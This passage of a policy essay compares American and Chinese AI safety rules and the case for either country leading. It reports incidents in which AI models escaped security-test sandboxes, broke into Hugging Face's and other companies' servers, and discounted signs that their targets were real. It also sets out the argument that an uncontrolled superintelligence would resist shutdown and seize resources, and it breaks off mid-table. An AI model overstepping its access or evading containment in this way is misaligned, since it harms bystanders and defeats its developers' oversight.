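The history supports Sheehan on one point. *Qiushi*'s website had already published a commentary on the danger in July, Zhong Yan's (2026) *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"). Zhong writes that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk, and cites the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance. Zhong also blames the July accident on America's market-led approach, which makes the danger look like a foreign failing. A web commentary carries less authority than an article in the journal, so the warning had moved up the hierarchy by November.

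The article appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, so editors may have wanted to prepare readers for talks about AI. If so, the article is better evidence about diplomacy than about regulation.

Party language sometimes becomes binding rules, but this can take years. In December 2016 Chinese leaders adopted the slogan that houses are for living in, not for speculation. Firm limits on property developers' borrowing, known as the "three red lines", came in August 2020, when some developers already owed more than they could repay. AI laboratories could change radically in that much time. The *Qiushi* article is useful because it makes it safer for Chinese officials to talk about human extinction, but it does not require laboratories to do anything.

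Other state media have been dismissive. In the *Beijing Youth Daily* column *最该被恐惧的，是手握“致命武器”的人*, Yu Yongjie (2026) argues that the people to fear are those holding the "deadly weapon". Yu writes that no technology has yet brought about doomsday, and that other people caused the disasters people have suffered. He thinks Westerners are anxious about AI because nobody restrains their rich companies, while Chinese people are calmer because they trust that anything that harms society's basic welfare will be corrected.

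Yu is right that people decide what to build and whether to release it, but he assumes that a strong state would know when to intervene. A model's own developers may not notice in time that it is escaping, and a government can have power over a company without knowing how to make the company's model safe.

The *Global Times* attacked Anthropic's call for slower development as a "Cold War" tactic, though a few days earlier it had reported the warnings of Anthropic's researchers quite neutrally, in an article that Cowhig translated. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) featured Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences under the headline "Better slow than sorry". Chinese editors seem to accept frightening predictions as science news but resent them when they come with an American request that China slow down.

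Officials and analysts make a similar distinction. In *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, Rao (2026) reports that Beijing did both in the same weekend. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia says in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. That objection is about who sets the terms, and it doesn't by itself show that Beijing takes the danger lightly.

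*What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports a more worrying view from Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei. Xu wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the risks that Americans were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks", though he also said that some balance was needed. Speeding up in order to feel the risks is a poor safety policy, because it increases them. People probably do take a danger more seriously once they have met it, but Chinese engineers can read about the American accidents, and at least one Chinese model has already evaded a test environment.

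ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* suggests that Beijing may see AI as an ordinary technology and will change its mind after a scare, as the White House did when it saw what Anthropic's Mythos could do. Aqib Zakaria, one of the participants in the discussion, thinks this "normal technology" view explains a lot about Xi's speech. If so, China's caution depends on the first serious accident alarming Beijing without being too large to survive.

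### What American authorities require

The American laws that deal most directly with losing control of a model are state laws. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, protects employees who report dangers, and requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Companies must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their own internal use of models, which Chinese registration does not cover.

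But California defines a reportable incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer counts in some circumstances. The July break-in by OpenAI's models injured nobody, so OpenAI may not have been required to report it, although it disclosed it anyway. A law meant to give early warning should cover accidents that hurt nobody, because they are the least harmful ones to learn from.

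Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is very little for a company such as Anthropic, which raised more than $81 billion when it went public in November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #86*, 2026). Bad publicity and lawsuits may deter companies more, and some people have already sued AI companies over loss of control.

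The Illinois law goes furthest in checking developers. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, but the audits don't start until 2028. Judging by the pace of AI progress in 2026, the first models audited will be far more capable than the ones legislators had in mind.

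An executive order in June 2026 led to a voluntary US federal framework for reviewing new models. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers test for loss of control or only for skills, such as hacking, that a foreign enemy could use.

The US order that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market in June suggests that officials were thinking mostly of foreign enemies. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that the order required the company to cut off all foreign nationals and that the Commerce Department didn't define the national security concerns behind it. Such an order may stop a foreign spy from using a model, but it does nothing to stop the model from escaping an American laboratory, which could happen without any foreign users. China's firmest rules have a similar gap because they regulate what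 chatbots tell the public. So far both governments have mostly restrained AI companies for reasons other than loss of control.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, deals more with the companies' own safety practices. "Super Intelligence" means AI in general. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, so the companies must hire auditors before anyone has settled what they should check.

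The commitments are voluntary, and the companies choose and pay their own auditors. Financial auditing has the same weakness. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, roughly half of it for consulting, and Andersen approved accounts that hid much of the company's debt. Investors still learn more about audited companies than unaudited ones. The Accord could also be valuable if the January standards are strict and the auditors can publish what they find, but it is too early to know whether either will be true.

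Some companies have gone beyond what these rules require. In October Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations, keeping the right to redact confidential information and ask for delays. The companies don't have to continue if the reports become embarrassing, but these are real checks by people who can see models before release.

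### The models that got out

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, could find and exploit security flaws. The researchers had relaxed the models' safety restrictions to measure their full ability, but had not given them direct internet access. The models still reached the internet and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, apparently looking for material about the test.

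Other developers soon reported accidents. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. Its staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during testing (CNN), and Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems (The Indian Express).

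Four of the leading American developers therefore failed at the fairly basic task of stopping systems they knew were good at hacking from reaching other people's computers. Part of the trouble was ordinary carelessness. This is partly encouraging, because engineers can fix a badly configured network, but it also means that a disaster would not require an especially cunning AI. The models' behaviour will be harder to fix. Nobody had told them to attack a bystander, and in several cases they went ahead despite signs that the target was real.

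The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, to investigate the break-in because the more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for the forensic work. GLM-5.2's lack of restrictions helped Hugging Face, but it also makes such a model dangerous in an attacker's hands.

Chinese models are capable of similar behaviour. In August Kimi K3, a model from the leading Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, bypassed a test environment run by the British government's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. Thorbecke also describes the model exploiting a loophole during security testing, but credits the finding to Frontier Security, an American company. The two accounts may describe the same test or separate ones. Neither mentions an intrusion into another organisation's systems, so the finding is less serious than the American incidents.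 DeepSeek's engineers also warn, in a recent paper co-written with the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy".

American companies have had more known accidents, but they are not necessarily more careless. In October, Thorbecke was still expecting the first serious Chinese incident. Chinese models may have caused fewer accidents because they are weaker at hacking, or because their developers test them less aggressively. Chinese companies may also have had accidents and not disclosed them.

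Nuclear history shows how misleading a public record can be. In 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plant in the Urals, and the Soviet government did not admit it until 1989. Someone comparing published accidents after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 would have thought the American nuclear industry much more dangerous than the Soviet one. Democracies hide things too. In 1949 the American nuclear plant at Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine over the countryside in a secret experiment, and local people didn't find out until 1986.

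American companies deserve credit for disclosing embarrassing failures, though they decided what counted as an incident and wrote most of the explanations themselves. OpenAI might also have struggled to keep the Hugging Face intrusion quiet, because Hugging Face had detected the intrusion into its own systems. Even so, engineers everywhere can learn from publicly disclosed accidents. Chinese regulators evidently did, since they included cases like these in their framework two months later.

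### Comparing the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, has independent experts grade American and Chinese developers in its *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek a D, and Alibaba a D-. No company scored above a D on "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

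Three American companies have better grades than the rest, but Meta and xAI, which are also American, do about as well as their Chinese competitors. So someone who wants a careful developer to lead should care a good deal about which company it is, not just whether it is American.

The index probably underrates the Chinese companies somewhat. The graders relied mainly on what companies publish and on their answers to a questionnaire, and American companies are more used to publishing safety policies. Chinese companies answer to the state and may do unpublished safety work at a regulator's request. The grades are also a year old. They don't cover Moonshot, and they predate the 2026 accidents at all three of the best-graded companies.

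Those accidents raise doubts about how much a good grade means, because a company can have excellent written policies and still leave a test computer connected to the internet. The index is a better measure of whether companies have thought about the problem than of whether they can solve it.

Anthropic, which had the highest score, admits that it doesn't have a solution. It reported on June 4 that AI now writes 80% of its code and that its typical engineer produces eight times as much code per day as two years earlier. It warned that rare cases of misalignment in current models could compound as models build their successors, "until we lose control of them". Goldstein thinks even this understates the danger. The company used its share sale documents to tell investors about existential dangers, and went ahead with the sale.

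A public statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, attacked that combination on November 18. More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have signed it. It calls Anthropic unsafe for warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it, and the organisers point out that in February the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Hiscott and Hendrycks work for the Center, so their account is not neutral, but Anthropic's own report supports the main factual point, that the company is speeding up a process it says it may not be able to control.

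Chinese laboratories are also moving toward AI that improves itself, and they talk about it less anxiously. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. He has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AI that matches people but not yet in AI that greatly exceeds them. An engineer who expects progress to level off near human ability has less reason to plan for losing control. Thorbecke cites Zilan Qian's argument that China is further along with self-improvement than many Westerners realise, partly because Chinese researchers use different words for it. American officials who search Chinese papers for the American term could miss the work.

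### What outsiders cannot see

The American public cannot see the rules for federal reviews, the models that companies have built but not released, or most of what the security agencies do with AI. Goldstein mentions reports that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the NSA to work on offensive cyber operations. None of the state laws lets the public see such work, and an accident there could stay secret for as long as the Hanford experiment did.

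Outsiders cannot see how models performed in China's registration tests, whether companies there tell regulators about accidents, or what the regulators do when they hear of one. A Chinese company might have strict controls and an excellent record, or it might equally have had an accident like the one in July, without anyone abroad knowing.

Open-weight releases partly make up for this. Researchers in any country can download an open-weight Chinese model and test it without the Chinese government's permission, whereas outside testers of a closed American model depend on the access its developer allows. But researchers can't learn anything from a downloaded model about the company's unreleased systems, the security of its computers or how quickly its staff would notice an escape.

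The public evidence gives little reason to trust either country's competence. American companies have admitted to accidents. The judgment of China is less certain, and could be too harsh or too lenient, because it is based on one or two outside tests and a lack of information. The United States has a modest advantage because it has more checks that people outside the companies can use, including state laws, lawsuits and evaluators with access to unreleased models. But most of those checks are less than a year old or have not yet begun, and the companies they are supposed to restrain have already let their models loose on other people's computers.

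## Weighing an American lead against a Chinese one

If engineers in both countries learned to make even the most capable AI do whatever its owners want, everyone else would have to worry about what those owners want. Some people think that who leads matters much less than whether anyone can keep control of AI. But American policy relies heavily on the belief that a Chinese lead would be far worse than an American one.

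### The argument for a democratic lead

Anthropic has made this argument at the greatest length. Jack Clark, one of its founders, presented it to a House committee in 2025, and Amodei has developed it in several essays. The argument starts from the fact that tyrants have long depended on people who can refuse orders. The East German secret police employed about 91,000 people to watch a country of 16 million and still could not listen to everyone. When some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in October 1989, the police and troops waiting for them held back.

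*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes AI that would remove this check. Amodei calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. A government could use it to read billions of conversations and find disloyal groups while they were still small (quoted in Euronews, 2026). Armed drones under its direction would fire on a crowd if ordered to.

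Such a government might also dominate other countries. Amodei compares the contest to a war between humans and mice. He doubts that nuclear weapons would deter the stronger side, because AI might find hidden submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. Recursive self-improvement might also let the leading country keep extending its lead. He concludes that no autocracy should be the first to develop such powerful AI.

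China is the obvious worry because it is the only autocracy with laboratories near the frontier. Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper, *2028*, argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built Claude Mythos first, the Party would have been the first to use a model that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticizes most of the paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, but he grants this point some validity because China's rules might require a laboratory to report security flaws to the government first. American companies do something similar by choice. Anthropic and OpenAI told Washington about the encryption flaws before telling the public.

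The argument for an American lead depends on American courts, elections and newspapers being able to discover and stop an abuse of AI, not on Americans being kinder than Chinese people. The equivalent Chinese institutions mostly cannot do so when the Party is responsible for the abuse.

Clark (2025) adds in *Testimony of Jack Clark* that AI systems reflect the societies that build them. Anthropic tested this by having DeepSeek's R1 model act as an online moderator, with very little guidance on what to remove. R1 judged posts much as a Chinese censor would. It was also harsher on posts that criticised human rights violations by the governments of Saudi Arabia, India and the United States. So a website in any country that used R1 as a moderator might shield its own government from criticism. However, Anthropic was testing a competitor's product, and the model is now well out of date.

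Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most worrying potential abuser of AI and democracies with strong AI second, ahead of other autocracies and AI companies. He would let democracies use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and he rules out mass surveillance of citizens and mass propaganda entirely. He is therefore defending a lead held by a government under strict limits, most of which Congress has not yet written into law.

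### The companies that gain from it

Anthropic makes money if people accept this argument. According to The Decoder, critics point to Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps US immigration officers track migrants. Clark told Congress that all 18 US intelligence agencies were using Anthropic's models. The *2028* paper recommends that the government tighten chip controls, act against distillation and help export American AI. Each of these measures would either hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors or bring Anthropic customers.

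People also move between Anthropic and the government. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how some of President Biden's advisers came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. One of the White House advisers it names, Tarun Chhabra, later testified to the Senate for Anthropic. Ding complains that many of the people best placed to criticise the company's China policy now work there or would like to.

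None of this makes the argument wrong, and Anthropic has sometimes acted against its own financial interest. Chhabra (2025) told senators that Anthropic was the only frontier company to refuse service, anywhere in the world, to firms majority-owned by entities in China or other restricted regions, a policy that loses it sales. But Anthropic could still profit if its forecasts about China are believed, so they warrant caution and need to be checked against evidence from people with no commercial stake.

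### What a lead would be worth

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei never explains how a better model would lead to military domination. A country can have the best model and still be short of drones, factories, electricity or engineers. The US might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI in more vehicles and hospitals. Bauschard wants to know what an advantage would let one side do to the other, whether the other side could counter it, and whether the advantage would last beyond the next model release.

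Ding's research on earlier technologies supports these doubts. Electricity took decades to change armies, and it mattered more for communications, transport and supplies than for spectacular weapons. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, although China has strong cloud companies. So China might get less out of its AI models even if they matched American ones.

Anthropic replies that armies can field a new AI capability within weeks. The American military's experience partly supports both sides. The Pentagon began its Maven project, which uses AI to pick out possible targets, in 2017, and took years to connect the software to sensors, commanders and weapons. Once an army has done that work, it can quickly replace one model with a better one. Ding's joke that AGI is always two years away has also become less convincing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his essay proposing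 a slowdown, Amodei (2026) reports that progress has sped up drastically since about the summer because AI increasingly helps to build its successors.

An ordinary advantage is very different from a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as one large enough for "complete world domination" (quoted in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*). An essay in Lawfare argues that military technology has always spread to rivals who could afford to build it, and that digital technology is even easier to copy. On that view, a country could make its lead permanent only by crippling its rival.

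The atomic bomb shows how quickly a lead can disappear. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949 with the help of designs that spies had stolen from Los Alamos. A spy who stole an AI model's weights would have the finished product rather than a design, and would need only chips to run it, so a company could lose a lead that took a year to build within hours.

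The essayist Gwern, in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, asks people who want to race what they would do after winning. If the US built AGI a year or two before China, Beijing would see that it was possible and hurry to build its own. American leaders could hack the Chinese laboratories, bomb them, sell China access, or enjoy a year of rapid growth and wait. Gwern thinks most supporters of the race haven't chosen an option, and that leaders would probably pick whatever was easiest at the time.

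In Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to write the rules, attract allies and bargain with Beijing over safety from a position of strength. This is a better plan than waiting, but it leaves out the hardest part, which is what China would have to accept before it caught up and what Washington should do if China refused. A widening gap might also provoke China into moving against Taiwan, as the Cairo Review essay warned, instead of pushing it to accept terms.

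Rhetoric about winning also exaggerates the practical choice. In an online discussion of Tomás B.'s *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, one reply points out that people rarely get to choose between American AGI and Chinese AGI. More often they choose whether China gets it six to twelve months after America or three to six months after. If AI progress is steady, a few extra months are worth something, but probably not a serious risk of disaster. If AI can rapidly improve itself, those months could be decisive, but the winner would then have more power than any government should be trusted with. The case for racing is therefore strongest when people would most need protection from the winner, including an American one.

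### Whether American checks would survive

If AI frees Chinese rulers from depending on police and clerks, it does the same for an American president. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes this point in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Democracies have done well partly because states needed their citizens to work, invent things and fight. If a state no longer needs its citizens, they lose much of the power that made their votes count.

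Formal checks also depend on officials who are willing to refuse. In 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. A third official carried out the order, but the public outcry helped end Nixon's presidency. An obedient AI system would carry out such an order, and people outside the White House might never learn of it.

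American law also permits more surveillance than most people realise. Amodei thinks the government could probably record every conversation in a public place without breaking the Constitution, and AI could then infer each citizen's loyalties from the recordings. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes closing another gap, which lets agencies buy Americans' personal data from private companies and analyse it in bulk. He also wants to require autonomous weapons to respond to court orders and to ban their use inside the country. These are good proposals, and they are needed because Americans still lack much of the protection they are supposed to have.

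A dispute in early 2026 tested the existing checks. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February, after Anthropic refused to drop them, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon moved to label it a supply-chain risk, a label normally used to exclude companies that a foreign enemy might use for sabotage. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said that it contained similar limits. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

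A company openly defied the military over surveillance, and a judge took its side within a month. That is very hard to imagine in China. After the entrepreneur Jack Ma criticised financial regulators in October 2020, they stopped his company Ant from selling shares, and he disappeared from public view for about three months.

But the dispute also shows how weak the protection is. The two limits were terms in a private contract, and the government tried to punish the company for insisting on them. If Anthropic had needed the money more or its management had cared less, Americans might never have heard about the issue. A law against AI surveillance would protect them whichever company won the contract.

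### What the two governments already do with AI

China has used AI most harshly in Xinjiang, the home of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. Anthropic's paper describes how security agencies there combined face recognition, biometric records and communications monitoring. Leaked documents published in *China Cables* (2019) by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists show that a police data system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and formally detained another 706. The Chinese government describes the camps as vocational schools that helped prevent terrorism. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.

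The police did this with software far weaker than today's, and they still needed many officers to visit homes and run the camps. Better AI could do more of the sorting and watching. The police campaign is the best evidence for Amodei's fear, because the Chinese government has already shown what it will do with this kind of technology.

Censorship affects more people but does less damage to each. Chatbots in China must avoid or distort subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. Foreigners can often get around this. Ding notes that the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to remove the censorship and offered that version to its users. Chinese companies cannot legally do the same at home.

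The United States has no programme like the one in Xinjiang, but it has spied on its own people in secret. The NSA had collected records of most Americans' phone calls for years when Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed it in 2013. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. So the system did correct itself, but only because of a leak, and Snowden then had to live abroad.

America's use of AI in war is harder to defend. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, although planners may have checked many of the targets in advance. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children.

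Nobody has publicly established whether AI caused that mistake. Press reports citing US officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir, which supplies Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran on Claude at the time. In June, Amodei said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

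Careless people with old maps could have hit the school without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because officials had the wrong location for their target. But AI lets an army choose targets faster than people can properly check them, and a commander under pressure will be tempted to use that speed. Amodei's answer is also troubling for anyone who relies on companies as a check. If the head of the company doesn't know whether its model helped select a school as a target, the company cannot enforce its limits on military use.

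China has no comparable record, mainly because it has not fought a major war since 1979. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military is buying systems based on DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support hacking. We do not know how carefully the military would use these systems, and its secrecy in other areas is not reassuring.

On this evidence, people under Chinese rule have much more to fear from their government's AI than people under American rule have from theirs. For foreigners the comparison is closer. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply to Amodei, points out that he expects the Chinese people to suffer most from the Party's AI, and repression at home does not prove that a government will attack others. Mowshowitz thinks the United States is presumably the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on other nations. An Iranian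 who has just lived through an American bombing campaign may agree, but people in Taiwan have good reason to disagree, since Beijing claims the island and has threatened to take it by force.

### The case that China spreads AI and America hoards it

Chinese developers have a moral argument of their own. On September 14, Liu Shengyu, a developer at DeepSeek, published a long WeChat post that drew more than 100,000 views in two days. The South Korean site iNews24 described it in *中 딥시크 개발자 "엔트로픽 AI 장악은 히틀러가 원폭 선점하는 격"* (2026). Liu expects AI to lead either to communism, with abundance for everyone, or to something like the ruined world of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*. He argues that if a few companies control most of the resources, a tiny group of people will have the best AI and come close to "mechanical ascension", while everyone else has only weak models and finds it increasingly hard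 to rise.

Liu wants the best AI to be open and cheap for all, and doesn't believe Anthropic or OpenAI will make it so. Liu added, while admitting to some exaggeration, that Anthropic controlling AGI would be about as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The next day Liu wrote that attacking Anthropic had not been the point and that these were personal views. ABC Color's *Un ingeniero de la china DeepSeek alerta contra la concentración* (2026) presented the post to readers in Paraguay as a warning about American companies. But by the Korean account, Liu counted DeepSeek among the few companies that should not control AI, so the argument was more even-handed than the headlines suggested.

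The charge of hoarding is partly fair. Anthropic first gave Mythos only to selected partners, and it refuses to serve Chinese-owned companies even outside China. Washington's June order also cut foreigners off from its best models. There were security reasons for each decision, but they would not have helped a hospital in Brazil that lost access.

Chinese models do reach people. In July, the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of AI systems, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The companies do not sacrifice much by giving their models away. DeepSeek reported that it trained R1 for $294,000, according to *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution. That figure excludes the much larger cost of the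 model R1 was built on, but it is still tiny by American standards.

Open models also serve the Chinese state. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that cheap AI in factories, logistics and robots produces real-world data that strengthens Chinese industry. *China's AI competition strategy*, from the German research institute MERICS, warns that Europe could quickly become dependent on Chinese models. This dependence is milder than it would be with closed models, because users keep what they have downloaded, but they still depend on China for new versions.

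A deeper problem with Liu's argument is that a model without chips gives people little power. A student can download the same weights as a ministry, but the ministry can run a million copies while the student runs one. Participants in ChinaTalk's podcast on Kimi considered whether such differences in compute might matter more than the gap between models. Free weights help companies and smaller countries compete with larger rivals. They do much less to help citizens such as the Uyghurs against their own rulers, because the police can download the weights too and the state controls the cameras and the camps.

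Chinese companies may also become less generous with their models if they take the lead. Companies that are behind have good commercial reasons to give models away, and those reasons weaken once they are ahead. OpenAI eventually published the full weights of GPT-2 in 2019, then kept those of GPT-3 private the following year. Anthropic claimed in May that Chinese laboratories were starting to keep their best models to themselves, though Moonshot and others have since released very strong ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says that its top models are likely to stay open and that openness and profit can coexist, according to The Express Tribune's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026). But the Party could take control of his best model, whatever he prefers, if it thought the model was important enough.

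The open releases benefit the world now, and they count in China's favour. But they are weak evidence of how China would behave with a large lead, because they come from companies that don't have one.

### How the choice looks from other countries

People elsewhere tend to trust neither country very much. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reported that across 25 countries surveyed that year, a median of 53% of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Few of the most capable models come from Europe, so people may trust the EU partly because it has less to gain from lenient rules.

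The American advantage in that survey is modest and depends on which countries are surveyed. Many of the 25 countries are American allies, and Pew's 2026 survey found more trust in China in places such as Bangladesh and Pakistan. Both surveys also covered regulating AI, not what a government would do with superintelligence.

Tomás B., who is a citizen of neither country, asks what life would be like for a foreigner under each. One person replies that they expect China to share the wealth more equally, since American workers have received little of the growth of recent decades. Another answers that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism", and that Americans can change course at the next election. Both are talking mostly about how a government treats its own citizens, who have some claim on it, while a foreigner depends on its generosity.

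American foreign aid has been large but unreliable. The US programme against HIV, which President George W. Bush started in 2003, has saved about 25 million lives, mostly in Africa. In 2025 the Trump administration abruptly froze foreign aid and closed the agency that delivered much of it, and clinics that relied on the money had to turn patients away. China has built roads, ports and power stations in many of the same countries, mostly by lending them the money. Neither record suggests that foreigners could count on a share of the wealth from superintelligence without a firm agreement.

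Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies whose members would share chips and the economic benefits of AI, defend one another, and deny chips to their adversaries. Other countries could join if they met its standards, including a ban on AI-powered repression. He wants joining to bring large benefits and staying out to have clear drawbacks.

For a country such as Kenya or Indonesia, this could be much better than hoping for goodwill. But the coalition would rely heavily on American technology, and a member that quarrelled with Washington could lose access to it. The US would also have to meet the standards, and Amodei himself says its laws on surveillance and autonomous weapons need to change first. If the other members could hold the US to those standards, they would have less need to trust its intentions.

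## Testing the argument that survival matters more than who leads

Whether the United States or China leads matters much only if the leading country can control what it builds. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think neither country could. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. If they are right, it hardly matters whether Xi's values are worse than Trump's.

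### The argument step by step

The reasoning has two premises and two conclusions:

1. Nobody can yet control a superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence that nobody controlled would kill everyone or permanently take away their power.
3. So it makes no difference whose values its builders meant it to serve.
4. So preventing anyone from building one comes before deciding who should lead.

Many people who build AI accept that nobody can yet control a superintelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep going at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in September that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", in a post quoted in Smith's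 *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026). Amodei has said that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models, according to Miotti's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026).

The claim that an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone is more speculative. The usual reasoning is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more computers, energy and money, and that a system cannot reach its goal if someone switches it off. A superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would therefore have a reason to gather resources and stop people from interfering. It could kill people as a side effect of doing this, without hating them.

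That reasoning is a better argument that humans would lose power than that they would go extinct. Humans took over most of the gorillas' habitat, but some gorillas survive in reserves because people chose to keep them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September, expects that without better alignment people "will permanently lose control" of a superintelligence, and that "most people could die". Still, neither Washington nor Beijing would choose a future in which some people survive at a machine's discretion.

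In *Aligned to whom?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares call the choice of values "moot" for now, because nobody can reliably give an AI any particular goals. They describe superintelligence as "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp". They suggest that an AI should eventually work out and serve what all living people would want if they knew more and were more the kind of people they wished to be. But they consider discussing whose values an AI should serve a trap at present, because leaders who think of superintelligence as a prize will race to get it.

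The conclusion that a developer's values don't matter follows only if the developer is nearly certain to lose control of advanced AI. If it has a fair chance of keeping control, its values matter too, and one has to weigh them against the danger of losing control.

### Putting numbers on it

Let p be the chance of losing control of a superintelligence if a given country leads, and let v be the value of that country's success. Extinction has a value of 0, and for simplicity so does any permanent loss of control. A country's lead is then worth (1 − p)v, the chance of success times its value.

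Call someone's home country A and its rival B. A lead by the rival is better when (1 − p_B)v_B is greater than (1 − p_A)v_A. If both values are positive, this is the same as

v_B/v_A > (1 − p_A)/(1 − p_B).

In other words, the rival has to be careful enough to make up for having worse values. An American might set v_A at 1 and v_B at 0.6, meaning that Chinese success would be 60% as good as American success. A Chinese reader can swap the countries. These are some results, with risks chosen only for illustration:

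| Risk under A | Risk under B | Value of A's lead | Value of B's lead | Better leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.54 | B |
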